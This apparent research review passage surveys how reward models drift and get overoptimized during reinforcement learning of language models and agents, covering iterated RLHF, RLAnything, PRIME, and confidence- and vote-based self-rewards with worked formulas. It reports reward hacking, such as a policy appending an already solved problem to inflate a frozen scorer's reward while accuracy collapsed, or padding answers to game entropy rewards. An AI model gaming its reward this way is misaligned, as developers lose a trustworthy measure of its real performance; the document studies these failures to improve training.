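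If the separate judge gave better results under both selection and conditioning, that would support training a reward model even for agents that can read their own assessments. If conditioning worked better than selection with both judges, Self-Guide's gains during an attempt would be evidence for written feedback in general, regardless of who writes it. The strongest evidence for self-generated guidance would be that the agent's own assessments helped it more than those of the separate judge of equal size.

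## What happens when the reward and the policy are updated separately

The policy can't change a separate reward model's parameters, but each policy update changes the attempts that the reward model scores. After enough updates, these attempts may look very different from the ones the reward model learned from, and its scores become unreliable.

Suppose a reward model for the cloth task learns from an early policy that rarely finds a sink. The few attempts that reach one usually succeed, so the model learns to score any visit to a sink highly. This works well for the early policy. But a policy trained on the score may then return to the sink repeatedly without the cloth, and the reward model's training data contains no examples in which such visits were useless. In Choudhury's longer training run, success fell while the reward model's scores kept rising.

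### The overoptimization law

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this damage grows. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then trained policies against the smaller models. This let them compare the score a policy was trained on with the gold score it was supposed to improve.

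They measured a policy's distance from its starting version as d = √KL(policy ‖ starting policy). Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α sets how quickly the score rises at first and β how quickly the reward model's errors cancel the gain. When the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of n answers, the curve was R(d) = d(α − βd).

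The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope, α − β log d − β, is zero, which gives d = e^(α/β − 1). With made-up values of α = 1.5 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = e² ≈ 7.4.

| Distance d | KL, equal to d² | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.85 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 3.69 |
| 14 | 196 | 2.53 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0 |

The smaller reward model's score keeps rising after the gold score peaks, so a developer who sees only the smaller model's score gets no warning. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the damage, while the size of the policy hardly affected the shape of the curve. The formula summarises measurements on single answers scored by a fixed reward model. To estimate α and β, a developer needs the gold score, which in real training means new human labels or task outcomes.

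### Why more of the same data doesn't help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why even unlimited data from the starting policy may not prevent this failure. They describe it as covariate shift under a misspecified model. In covariate shift, the inputs change (here, the policy's answers) while the rule for judging them (people's preferences) stays the same. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the rule exactly, so training can only find the best approximation for the inputs in the data.

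For example, suppose people prefer longer answers up to 100 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. The best-fitting line slopes upwards for a starting policy that writes 20 to 80 words, but downwards for a later policy that writes 120 to 180. A million more short answers would only make the estimate of the upward slope more precise.

Ackermann and colleagues correct for the shift by reusing the old labelled pairs with new weights. If π₁ is the policy that wrote the answers and πᵢ the current one, each pair's loss gets the weight

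w = [πᵢ(preferred) · πᵢ(rejected)] / [π₁(preferred) · π₁(rejected)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the policy that generated the pair to write the preferred answer, and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Weighting the pairs requires no new labels, because people's preference between two answers doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. But it does require more data. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows with the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so if the largest weight is ten times as large, the same guarantee requires about 100 times as many pairs.

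In their experiments, they retrained the reward model after every 100,000 answers and changed the KL penalty to keep the policy close to its most recent version instead of the original one. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the policy's summaries to reference summaries, with one run per method.

| Training of a 1B policy | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 59.6 |
| Fixed reward model, KL penalty from the latest policy | 67.5 |
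| Reweighted reward model, KL penalty from the latest policy | 71.7 |

Of the 12.1 points gained, 7.9 came from the new KL penalty alone. The reweighting was also very weak. To avoid extreme weights, Ackermann and colleagues used a formula that kept the ratio below 10 and then raised it to the power of 0.001, so no pair could gain more than about 0.2 percent in weight. A pair that the current policy would almost never write could lose more, with its weight falling to about 0.82 at a ratio of e^−200. Stronger weighting didn't help in another comparison, where a power of 0.03 gave a win rate of 72.2 percent and a power of 0.001 gave 74.3 percent. The theory explains the problem well, but the experiments are only weak evidence for this particular solution.

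Reweighting would be even harder for agents. If each of 50 actions is 1.2 times as likely under the new policy, the whole attempt is about 9,100 times as likely. If no early attempt opened the fridge, the reward model can't learn what is inside it from those attempts, however they are weighted.

### Retraining on new labels

Developers can avoid these limits by labelling the policy's latest attempts. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this over four rounds. In each round, a 7B gold model labelled new answers to 1,000 instructions, a much smaller reward model learned from the labels, and a 410M policy was trained against that reward model.

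In the first round, policies with a KL above about 200 from the initial policy had negative gold scores. In the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive at similar distances. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Choudhury's AgentPRM also gained much less in its third round than in its second, although it may have been close to its ceiling.

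Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping all earlier labels and restarting the policy from its original version each round. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimized, even with a better reward model, partly because their answers had become less varied.

Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, continued training from the previous policy, and it kept improving. Their KL penalty had a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.0001 for Wolf and colleagues, and the larger penalty may have prevented the policy from doing lasting damage. Whether training continues or restarts matters for agents, because an agent that restarts every round has to relearn everything it discovered about its environment.

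### RLAnything

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, update the reward model continuously, alongside the policy. On ALFWorld, the policy is a 7B Qwen2.5 model and the reward model a separate 14B one. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy attempts each task eight times, and each attempt gets an outcome O of 1 for success or −1 for failure.
2. The reward model evaluates every step three times. Each evaluation reasons about the step and ends in a verdict S of 1 or −1.
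3. The policy learns from the outcome plus the average verdict, and the reward model learns from how well each verdict agrees with that total.
4. If the policy succeeds too often or too rarely at a task, a third model rewrites it.

The reward for step i is

R_i = O + λ · (average of the verdicts on step i)

where λ is normally 1. GRPO-style training then compares steps at the same position in different attempts, so unlike in Self-Guide, two steps of one attempt can receive different credit. Each verdict earns a consistency reward of R_i × S.

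Suppose two of the three verdicts approve of cleaning the cloth and one disapproves.

| | The attempt succeeds | The attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's reward for the step | 1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.33 | −1 + 1/3 ≈ −0.67 |
| Reward for each approving verdict | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| Reward for the disapproving verdict | −1.33 | 0.67 |

When λ is 1, the verdicts can cancel the outcome but never reverse its sign. The reward model therefore learns to rate steps in successful attempts as good and steps in failed ones as bad. If the agent cleans the cloth properly but later fails the task, training pushes the reward model towards rating the cleaning as bad. Over many attempts, such errors partly cancel out, because cleaning occurs in more successes than failures.

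A more serious gap is that the outcome never corrects mistakes the reward model makes with confidence. The update compares the three verdicts on a step with one another, so if the reward model always rates a useless action as good, the three identical verdicts produce no update.

In RLAnything, Wang and colleagues also prove when repeated verdicts can separate successes from failures. Let p₊ be the probability that a verdict approves of a step from a successful attempt, and p₋ the probability that it disapproves of a step from a failed one. If p₊ + p₋ is greater than 1, the average of m verdicts ranks the successful step higher with a probability of at least

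1 − exp(−m(p₊ + p₋ − 1)²/4)

If both probabilities are 0.6, it takes 300 verdicts to guarantee 95 percent accuracy, while the experiments used three. The proof also assumes the verdicts are independent, but repeated verdicts from one model are likely to share the same errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

A second theorem shows that the consistency reward trains both probabilities, but gives almost all the weight to one of them if the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Tasks are rewritten to avoid this imbalance. In one example, the agent succeeded in one of eight attempts to clean a potato and put it in the microwave. Changing the potato to a cup raised its success rate to one half. The theorem concerns how well a verdict predicts the final outcome, not whether the step was good.

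The table shows success rates on ALFWorld and on OSWorld, where agents operate a computer desktop. On OSWorld, the policy and the reward model both started from the same 8B Qwen3 model.

| What training updates | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | OSWorld, familiar | OSWorld, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.0 | 44.9 | 40.4 | 16.1 |
| Policy | 51.1 | 59.3 | 48.3 | 19.8 |
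| Policy and reward model | 55.6 | 61.8 | 49.6 | 20.0 |
| Policy, reward model and tasks | 60.2 | 63.6 | 52.1 | 21.3 |

Updating the reward model added 4.5 and 2.5 points on ALFWorld but only 1.3 and 0.2 on OSWorld. One likely reason is that the reward model had more room to improve on ALFWorld, where its judgments initially matched those of a stronger model only 47.0 percent of the time. Full training raised this to 56.4 percent. On OSWorld, agreement rose from 86.0 to 91.3 percent.

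Wang and colleagues then trained a policy with only the improved reward model, and this policy learned better than one trained only on outcomes. This could save work on tasks where people have to write a success test by hand. But the reward model had learned from such tests, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could do without them from the beginning.

Changing λ shows what the reward model's own verdicts contribute. When λ was 4 in the reward model's update, two approving verdicts could outweigh a failure. The reward model's agreement with the stronger model's step labels rose from 55.5 to 57.4 percent, while its accuracy at predicting outcomes fell from 62.4 to 60.2 percent. Judging steps and predicting outcomes are related skills, but training a model for one can make it worse at the other.

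### Implicit rewards that keep learning from outcomes

PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, obtains step scores without written verdicts. Its reward model is a second language model that starts from the same version as the policy. The score of an answer y is

r(y) = β log(π_φ(y) / π_ref(y))

where π_φ is the reward model and π_ref a fixed reference. Progress advantage takes a similar ratio from a policy that has finished training, whereas PRIME trains a separate model so that the ratio predicts success. For an outcome o of 1 or 0, the loss is

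−[o log σ(r(y)) + (1 − o) log(1 − σ(r(y)))]

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so taking the logarithm splits the total score into a sum of token scores. Training on final outcomes therefore also produces a score for every token.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's actions. Suppose β is 0.5, and the reward model makes taking the cloth exactly as likely as the reference does, cleaning it 1.6 times as likely, and putting it in the bathtub 1.2 times as likely. The scores are 0, 0.24 and 0.09. They add up to about 0.33, which gives a predicted success probability of 0.58. If the attempt succeeds, the update raises the total. A single attempt can't show which action deserves the credit, but taking the cloth also occurs in many failures, which push its score back down. Cleaning keeps more of its score because it occurs mostly in successes.

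PRIME updates both the policy and the reward model after each batch of attempts, training the reward model on the new outcomes. Cui and colleagues also tested a fixed reward model, which became less accurate as the policy changed, while the updated one became more accurate. Both reward models had parameters separate from the policy's, so the difference came only from training on new outcomes.

PRIME depends on reliable outcomes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on open-ended instructions, which have no single correct answer. After training, a 4B Qwen model's win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 fell from 50.0 to 43.4 percent.

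In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to agents. They train the reward model to give the better of two attempts at the same task a higher total reward. Each action's share of that total becomes a step reward, which they combine with the usual advantage for the whole attempt. The method needs only a ranking of attempts, so it also works where there is no pass or fail and a judge scores the conversation instead, though its accuracy then depends on the judge.

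### Reward models that learn from their own scores

Other systems update the reward model without new outside labels. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, assume that training improves the policy. After updating the policy, they label each new answer as better than the old policy's answer to the same prompt, and train the reward model on these pairs. They alternate between improving the policy and improving the reward model.

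This assumption fails when the policy has found a flaw in the reward model. The new answers then exploit the flaw, and training on the labels makes the reward model favor such answers even more. Shi and colleagues discard a pair if the reward model strongly prefers the old answer, and they keep the version of the policy whose answers the reward model scores highest. Neither check would catch the flaw, because both rely on the same reward model. Restarting from the original reward model in every round, and mixing in data labelled by that original model, probably provides more protection.

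The method worked over a short run. An 8B Llama policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 23.1 to 54.1 percent, compared with 47.2 percent for a similar method with a fixed reward model. The reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 84.7 to 87.0 percent, almost entirely because of gains on reasoning tasks. Shi and colleagues warn that overoptimization may return if the rounds continue indefinitely.

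*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes while processing an answer. A small added network combines these with the reward model's own representation of the text. After each policy update, R2M takes the answers to a prompt that the reward model scored highest and lowest as a preference pair, and uses it to train only the added network and the reward model's final scoring layer.

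One baseline updates the scoring layer in much the same way but has no access to the policy's hidden states. Comparing against it helps separate the effect of new data from the effect of access to the policy. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Reward model | Instructions, 8B Llama policy | Summaries, 2.8B Pythia policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4 | 75.3 |
| Updated on its own labels | 31.0 | 66.9 |
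| Updated on its own labels, with hidden states (R2M) | 34.5 | 81.6 |

Updating the reward model on its own labels helped slightly with instructions but reduced the win rate on summaries by 8.4 points. Training on new answers is therefore not enough if the model that needs correcting also labels them. Giving the reward model access to the policy's hidden states helped on both tasks. When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, the win rate on instructions dropped to 25.4 percent, so the gain came from what the states contained. However, R2M's reward model is less independent than a separate judge, because updating the policy changes one of the reward model's inputs, though not its parameters.

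*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang et al.) proposes SAVE, a method in which the reward model also learns from its own scores. SAVE predicts the average score for each prompt, then trains the reward model to raise its scores for answers well above that average and lower them for answers well below it. This raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0 to 77.3 percent. Accuracy fell to 68.6 percent in a simpler version that compared each answer with the actual average of its group instead of a learned prediction, so small choices in how a model labels its own data can determine whether it improves or gets worse.

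SAVE also roughly estimates how much a changing policy matters. Training only the reward model, with the policy fixed, gave 76.5 percent accuracy. Training both added 0.8 points with this policy and 0.3 points with a weaker one.

### Critics corrected by results

ECHO, from *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), trains a separate critic to write feedback on an agent's attempt. The agent reads the feedback and tries again, and the critic's reward depends on how much the result improves. A small improvement counts for more when the first attempt was already good, because it is harder to achieve. If the agent has outgrown a piece of advice, the second attempt is no better and the critic gets no reward.

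*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that acts as its own critic for open-ended requests, comparing pairs of its answers against written criteria. During reinforcement learning, the critic also keeps learning from tasks with automatic checks, such as mathematics and programming. These results correct its judgement of whether an answer is right but provide less evidence about whether an essay is clear or a reply is tactful. The developers have to assume that better judgement on the checked tasks carries over to the others.

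### Whether the two need the same parameters

Self-Guide (Wang et al.) cites drift as one reason to let the policy produce its own reward. The table shows how the other systems deal with drift and what can correct the reward model in the process.

| System | Where the score comes from | Outside correction during training |
|---|---|---|
| RLAnything | A separate model | Task outcomes |
| PRIME | A separate model | Task outcomes |
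| Implicit step rewards | A separate model | Outcomes or a judge's ranking |
| Mutual-Taught | A separate model | None |
| R2M | A separate model that reads the policy's hidden states | None |
| SAVE | A separate model | None |
| ECHO | A separate critic | Improvement in the task's result |
| Kimi K2 | The model as its own critic | Automatic checks on some tasks |
| Self-Guide | The policy | Task outcomes, but no check on each label |

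Most of these systems update the reward model and the policy together but keep their parameters separate. RLAnything and PRIME both did better with an updated reward model than with a fixed one, so a reward model can keep up with the policy without sharing its parameters. Self-Guide's failed attempt to use a pre-trained guide doesn't contradict this, because that guide was frozen as well as separate.

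Some results suggest that a reward model can also help policies it wasn't trained alongside. With SAVE, the 4B policy trained alongside the reward model won 53.3 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and a fresh policy trained with the finished reward model won 54.2 percent. Shi and colleagues trained a different policy, a 7B Mistral model, which reached 46.8 percent with their final reward model and 42.0 percent with the original one. However, these experiments used single answers, and an agent's policy can change what it encounters far more than a chatbot's can.

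Sharing parameters may still have advantages. It saves memory, and learning to judge can help the model act. RetroAgent showed this on WebShop, though the same training reduced a Llama model's success on Sokoban. R2M suggests that part of the benefit comes from access to the policy's internal state, which a separate judge can also be given.

The published success rates of Self-Guide and RLAnything aren't directly comparable. A 7B Qwen2.5 policy reached 95.3 percent on ALFWorld with Self-Guide and 63.6 percent on unfamiliar tasks with RLAnything. Plain GRPO already reached 83.6 percent in the Self-Guide experiments, so most of the gap must come from other differences in training and testing.

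### Separating shared parameters from fresh data

An experiment could vary the two factors independently, starting every judge and policy from the same model.

| | Judge learns from current attempts | Judge learns from stored early attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge shares the policy's parameters** | Shared and fresh | Shared and stale |
| **Judge has its own parameters** | Separate and fresh | Separate and stale |

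Every judge would learn to predict task outcomes, with the same loss and number of updates, and the policy would use the judge's scores in the same way in all four conditions. If only fresh data matters, the two fresh judges should produce equally good policies, and better ones than the stale judges produce. If sharing itself matters, a shared judge should produce a better policy than a separate one, even when both learn from the same attempts.

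A separate judge also adds parameters to the system, and those alone could improve performance. A fifth condition could control for this by sharing most of the network but keeping a small set of weights only for judging. Scores for RetroAgent varied by about 3 points between runs, and Self-Guide's internal reward added 4.1 points on average. Reliably detecting a 4.1-point difference would take about nine runs per condition.

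Researchers should also save the policy and the judge at regular intervals and have every saved judge score attempts from every saved policy. If a judge is accurate on attempts from early policies but not from recent ones, it has not kept up with the policy. If its accuracy falls on both, the problem has another cause, such as learning to act interfering with its ability to judge.

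## What a model can learn from its own confidence and agreement

A reward that is updated together with the policy stays current but can still be wrong. Some methods test this by removing the outside check. They train a model on problems without reference answers and reward it for being confident, or for giving the same answer in several attempts. Most of this work concerns mathematics, where each response ends in one short answer that researchers can later compare with the correct one.

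### Three rewards without an answer key

At each position in a response, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use it as the only reward in a method called Intuitor. For one position, it is

−(1/|V|) Σ_j log(|V| · p_j)

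where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p_j is the probability of token j. The reward for a response is the average over its positions. Entropy, −Σ_j p_j log p_j, falls as the model becomes more certain, so entropy-based methods reward its negative. The table shows both measures for a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
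| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |

The third kind of reward uses agreement. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sample N responses to a problem and take the most common answer as the label:

r_i = 1 if response i gives the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

Researchers call this majority voting, although the winning answer may have far less than half of the votes.

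### The case for confidence and voting

Language models tend to be less confident on problems they can't solve. Zhao and colleagues therefore expect a reward for confidence to favour reasoning that the model itself can follow. The reward requires no reference solutions or test programs, and it depends on every token of a response, not just the final answer. They trained a 3B Qwen2.5 model on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and code. The table gives accuracy in percent.

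| Training | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO with true answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| GRPO with voted answers | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, voting worked almost as well as true answers as a training reward. Intuitor came close and did better on code. A smaller model, with 1.5B parameters, improved from 0.2 to 71.1 percent on GSM8K when trained with Intuitor. Before training, it had answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of that gain probably came from learning to give readable answers.

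Zhao and colleagues also compared a frozen scorer with one that changed with the policy. Around step 100, the policy trained against the frozen scorer learned to append an easy, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. The policy scored by its own current version didn't do this, which supports updating reward and policy together.

Zuo and colleagues trained models on a benchmark's questions without the answers. They sampled 64 responses per question for the vote and used 32 of them for training. The score of a 7B Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 competition problems and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

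A model trained on labels from its own vote can become more accurate than the original model's vote. On one set of competition problems, the average accuracy of a trained 1.5B model was more than 20 points above the original vote's accuracy. Zuo and colleagues explain that the labels improve as the model does.

They also explain why wrong labels do limited damage. On AIME 2024, the voted answer was right for only 37 percent of problems at the start, yet 92 percent of the individual rewards were correct. Wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the voted answer was wrong, most of them differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0.

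Even when most rewards are correct, as with that 92 percent, training can still favor a wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer is 7 and eight responses give 3, 3, 5, 9, 2, 4, 6 and 7. The vote makes 3 the label, and five of the eight rewards are correct. But with GRPO, the two responses that gave 3 get an advantage of 1.73, while the correct response gets −0.58, the same as the other five. Whenever the label is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. The improvement must therefore come from problems with correct labels, or from general habits that help on all problems.

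Response length may be one such habit. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, a 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 25.9 to 71.2 percent while its average response shrank from 2,339 to 624 tokens. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so many of the original ones may have been cut off. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3 to 39.2 percent. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the model's lack of prior knowledge.

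### Why voting makes a model more certain

He and colleagues derive what a majority-vote reward does to one problem. In each round, training maximises

E[r] − β · KL(new policy ‖ policy at the start of the round)

The best policy for this objective has the same exponential form as in the derivation of progress advantage. It multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Responses with the majority answer have r = 1, so their probability grows by a factor of e^(1/β) before rescaling. All other responses have r = 0 and a factor of 1. If p is the probability of the majority answer at the start of the round, its probability under the best policy is

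p\* = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1 and p = 0.60, this gives 1.63 / (1.63 + 0.40) ≈ 0.80. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer. The next table shows accuracy over three rounds, first for a correct majority answer and then for a wrong one, with the correct answer starting at 0.30.

| Rounds | Accuracy, majority answer correct | Accuracy, majority answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
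| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

Researchers call it sharpening when training makes a model more certain of answers it already preferred. He et al. extend the analysis of sharpening to confidence rewards, which they express in a common form based on the model's own probabilities.

The repeated growth depends on updating the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy each round. If the reference remained the original model and the majority answer stayed the same, the best value would remain 0.80 however long training continued. However, a fixed reference offers little protection when β is small. Zhao and colleagues used a default β of 0.005, which would make the growth factor e^200 and allow near certainty.

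### Whether the probability must reach 1

A theorem by He and colleagues states that the majority answer's probability converges to 1. In the main text, they assume that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises in every round. These assumptions don't guarantee convergence to 1, because a probability can keep rising towards a lower limit. For example, the sequence 0.60, 0.65, 0.675, 0.6875 and so on approaches 0.70.

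Their appendix uses a stronger assumption. Real training covers only part of the distance to the best policy in each round:

p_(k+1) = p_k + η_k(p\*_(k+1) − p_k)

where η_k is the fraction covered in round k, and the appendix requires it to stay above some fixed positive number. This rules out stalling. At p = 0.70 and β = 1, the best value is 0.86, so a policy that covers at least a tenth of the distance must gain at least 0.016. The same argument works at every level below 1.

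One inequality in the proof is reversed, because it treats the fastest possible shrinkage of the remaining gap, 1 − p, as the slowest. The conclusion still holds under the appendix's assumptions once this is corrected. The gap shrinks most slowly at the start, and with an initial p = 0.60 and β = 1, each round removes at least 0.51η of it, where η is the smallest fraction of the distance to the best policy that any round covers. The stated rate, in which the gap shrinks to e^(−1/β) ≈ 0.37 of its size per round, applies only if every round reaches the best policy. If each round covers a tenth of the distance, the gap shrinks to about 0.94 of its size per round.

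The assumption that the majority answer never changes is harder to defend. *TTRL* uses 64 votes per problem, but He and colleagues normally use 8. If two answers have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the less likely one wins the majority vote about 29 percent of the time with 8 samples and about 5 percent with 64. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this sampling error from cases where the model's most probable answer is wrong, which more votes can't correct.

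He and colleagues checked the assumption on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples each. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15 percent to at least 98.5 percent in 50 steps. This confirms the mechanism under favourable conditions, since each run had only one problem and very little sampling error.

The theorem also doesn't explain all the experimental results. If every problem kept its original majority answer, accuracy on the training problems would settle at the accuracy of the original vote. Accuracy can rise above that level, as it did in *TTRL*, or collapse later only if some majority answers change during training.

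### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained a 1.7B Qwen3 model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Training on votes at first matched or exceeded training on true answers, but later the vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for five internal rewards, and performance eventually declined under nearly all settings. Even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

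The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | How training failed |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Very short answers |
| Low entropy at each token | Repetitive text |
| Average log-probability of the written tokens | Repetitive text |

The formulas explain most of these failures. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each score 0.35, while a hundred score less than 0.0001. The two entropy-based rewards are averages, which a model can raise by padding its response with predictable text. Intuitor resisted exploitation in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, which is consistent with the slow decline of self-certainty but doesn't show that longer training would be safe. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) also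 questions whether raising average self-certainty gives lasting gains, and replaces the average with comparisons between responses.

To see whether training corrected mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using average log-probability as the reward. The model's most probable response changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it already gave.

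Training on one problem could still help with another. In one experiment, a model was trained separately on each of six problems for which its highest-scoring response was usually wrong. Its answers to two of the problems changed from wrong to right even when it had trained only on a different one. The same two had changed when the model trained on them directly, so a general increase in certainty may have been enough to correct them.

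*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested how wrong labels affect training with votes. Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply after the labels had been getting worse for some time. When the researchers removed the wrong labels, training remained stable. This is good evidence that wrong votes cause the collapse, though removing them requires the true answers. *TraPO* (2025) instead uses a small labelled set alongside the unlabelled problems. With 10 percent of the labels, it performs nearly as well as fully supervised training.

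Wrong votes weren't always harmful, however. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which most sampled responses tended towards a wrong answer. After 100 steps, none of the training labels was correct, yet accuracy on two sets of competition problems had improved. The gain can't have come from learning the right answers to the training problems. Comparisons with random rewards would help show where it came from.

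The number of problems made a large difference. In another experiment, every run lasted 600 steps of 32 problems each.

| Training problems | Average visits per problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

He et al. repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems, using three random seeds. They suggest that a small set leads the model to memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

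With the largest set, the model saw each problem about once, so it had almost no chance to become more certain of one answer through repetition. The collapse must therefore have come mainly from updates on some problems affecting how the model answered others.

He and colleagues also test a model by measuring how long it takes to collapse, which they define as the point when the accuracy of the vote reward falls below 1 percent. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more from ordinary training with true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. The published version of the test needs the true answers because it measures reward accuracy against them, although the researchers describe it as label-free.

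### Self-verification on Countdown

By contrast, He and colleagues tested self-verification on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the policy judges its own expressions and has all the information it needs to check them. They trained 1.7B and 4B Qwen3 models on 4,000 puzzles, and both did much better with self-verification as the reward than with average log-probability. The reward's accuracy fell around step 200, as the policy began to exploit its own judgements, then recovered and stabilised above 0.5, while true accuracy kept rising.

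The ability to follow instructions also mattered. The 1.7B base model improved with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions improved with both, starting above 60 percent accuracy and finishing above 80. The result shows that a reward from the policy's own parameters can keep working when the task is easy to check. It offers less support for using written judgements as rewards in shopping or half-finished household tasks, where checking may be as hard as acting.

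### Why more problems can cause collapse

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains the effect of data size as a race between two processes in training. The model becomes more certain of its own answer to each problem, while the parameters shared across problems push it towards giving the same answer to all of them. Collapse happens if the second process is faster.

In the model, each problem has two possible answers, + and −. Its logit z is the logarithm of the odds of +, so the probability of + is p = σ(z). With three votes per problem, training on a single problem changes its logit by an average amount proportional to

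F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when + is more likely and negative when − is, so each problem moves towards the answer it already prefers. To connect N problems, Ding writes the logit of problem i as

z_i = u_i + λv

where u_i belongs to that problem, v is shared by all of them, and the coupling λ sets how strongly v affects each one. In a language model, v might stand for a general preference for short answers or for a particular number.

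If half the problems start at z = 0.5 and half at −0.5, their effects on v cancel. If random sampling then shifts every logit up by 0.1, the logits become 0.6 and −0.4, and the updates become F(0.6) ≈ 0.067 and F(−0.4) ≈ −0.047. These no longer cancel, so v moves further in the same direction. If the logits start at 2 and −2 instead, the same shift gives updates of 0.076 and −0.084, and v moves back. A shared shift grows only while |z| is below about 1.32, where the preferred answer has a probability below 0.79.

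More problems keep the model in this uncertain range for longer. Each u_i changes only when its own problem comes up, so with N problems it receives 1/N of the updates, while v receives all of them. If every problem starts with |z| = a, the shared push grows by a factor of e^Λ before the problems leave the range, where

Λ = λ² N ln[F\*/F(a)]

and F\* ≈ 0.096 is the largest value of F. A push of initial size δ can reverse answers once δe^Λ is about 1, which gives the critical number of problems

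N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F\*/F(a)])

Nobody sets δ directly, since it comes from random sampling. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when Λ was about 2.6, so 2.6 can replace ln(1/δ). For a = 0.5, F(a) ≈ 0.058 and ln(0.096/0.058) ≈ 0.514 before rounding. With λ = 0.1,

N_c ≈ 2.6 / (0.01 × 0.514) ≈ 506

The simulation with these values gave 536. The next table applies the formula to other values.

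| Initial logit a | Probability of preferred answer | Coupling λ | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.05 | about 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.1 | about 500 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.2 | about 130 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.1 | about 4,500 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.1 | no collapse |

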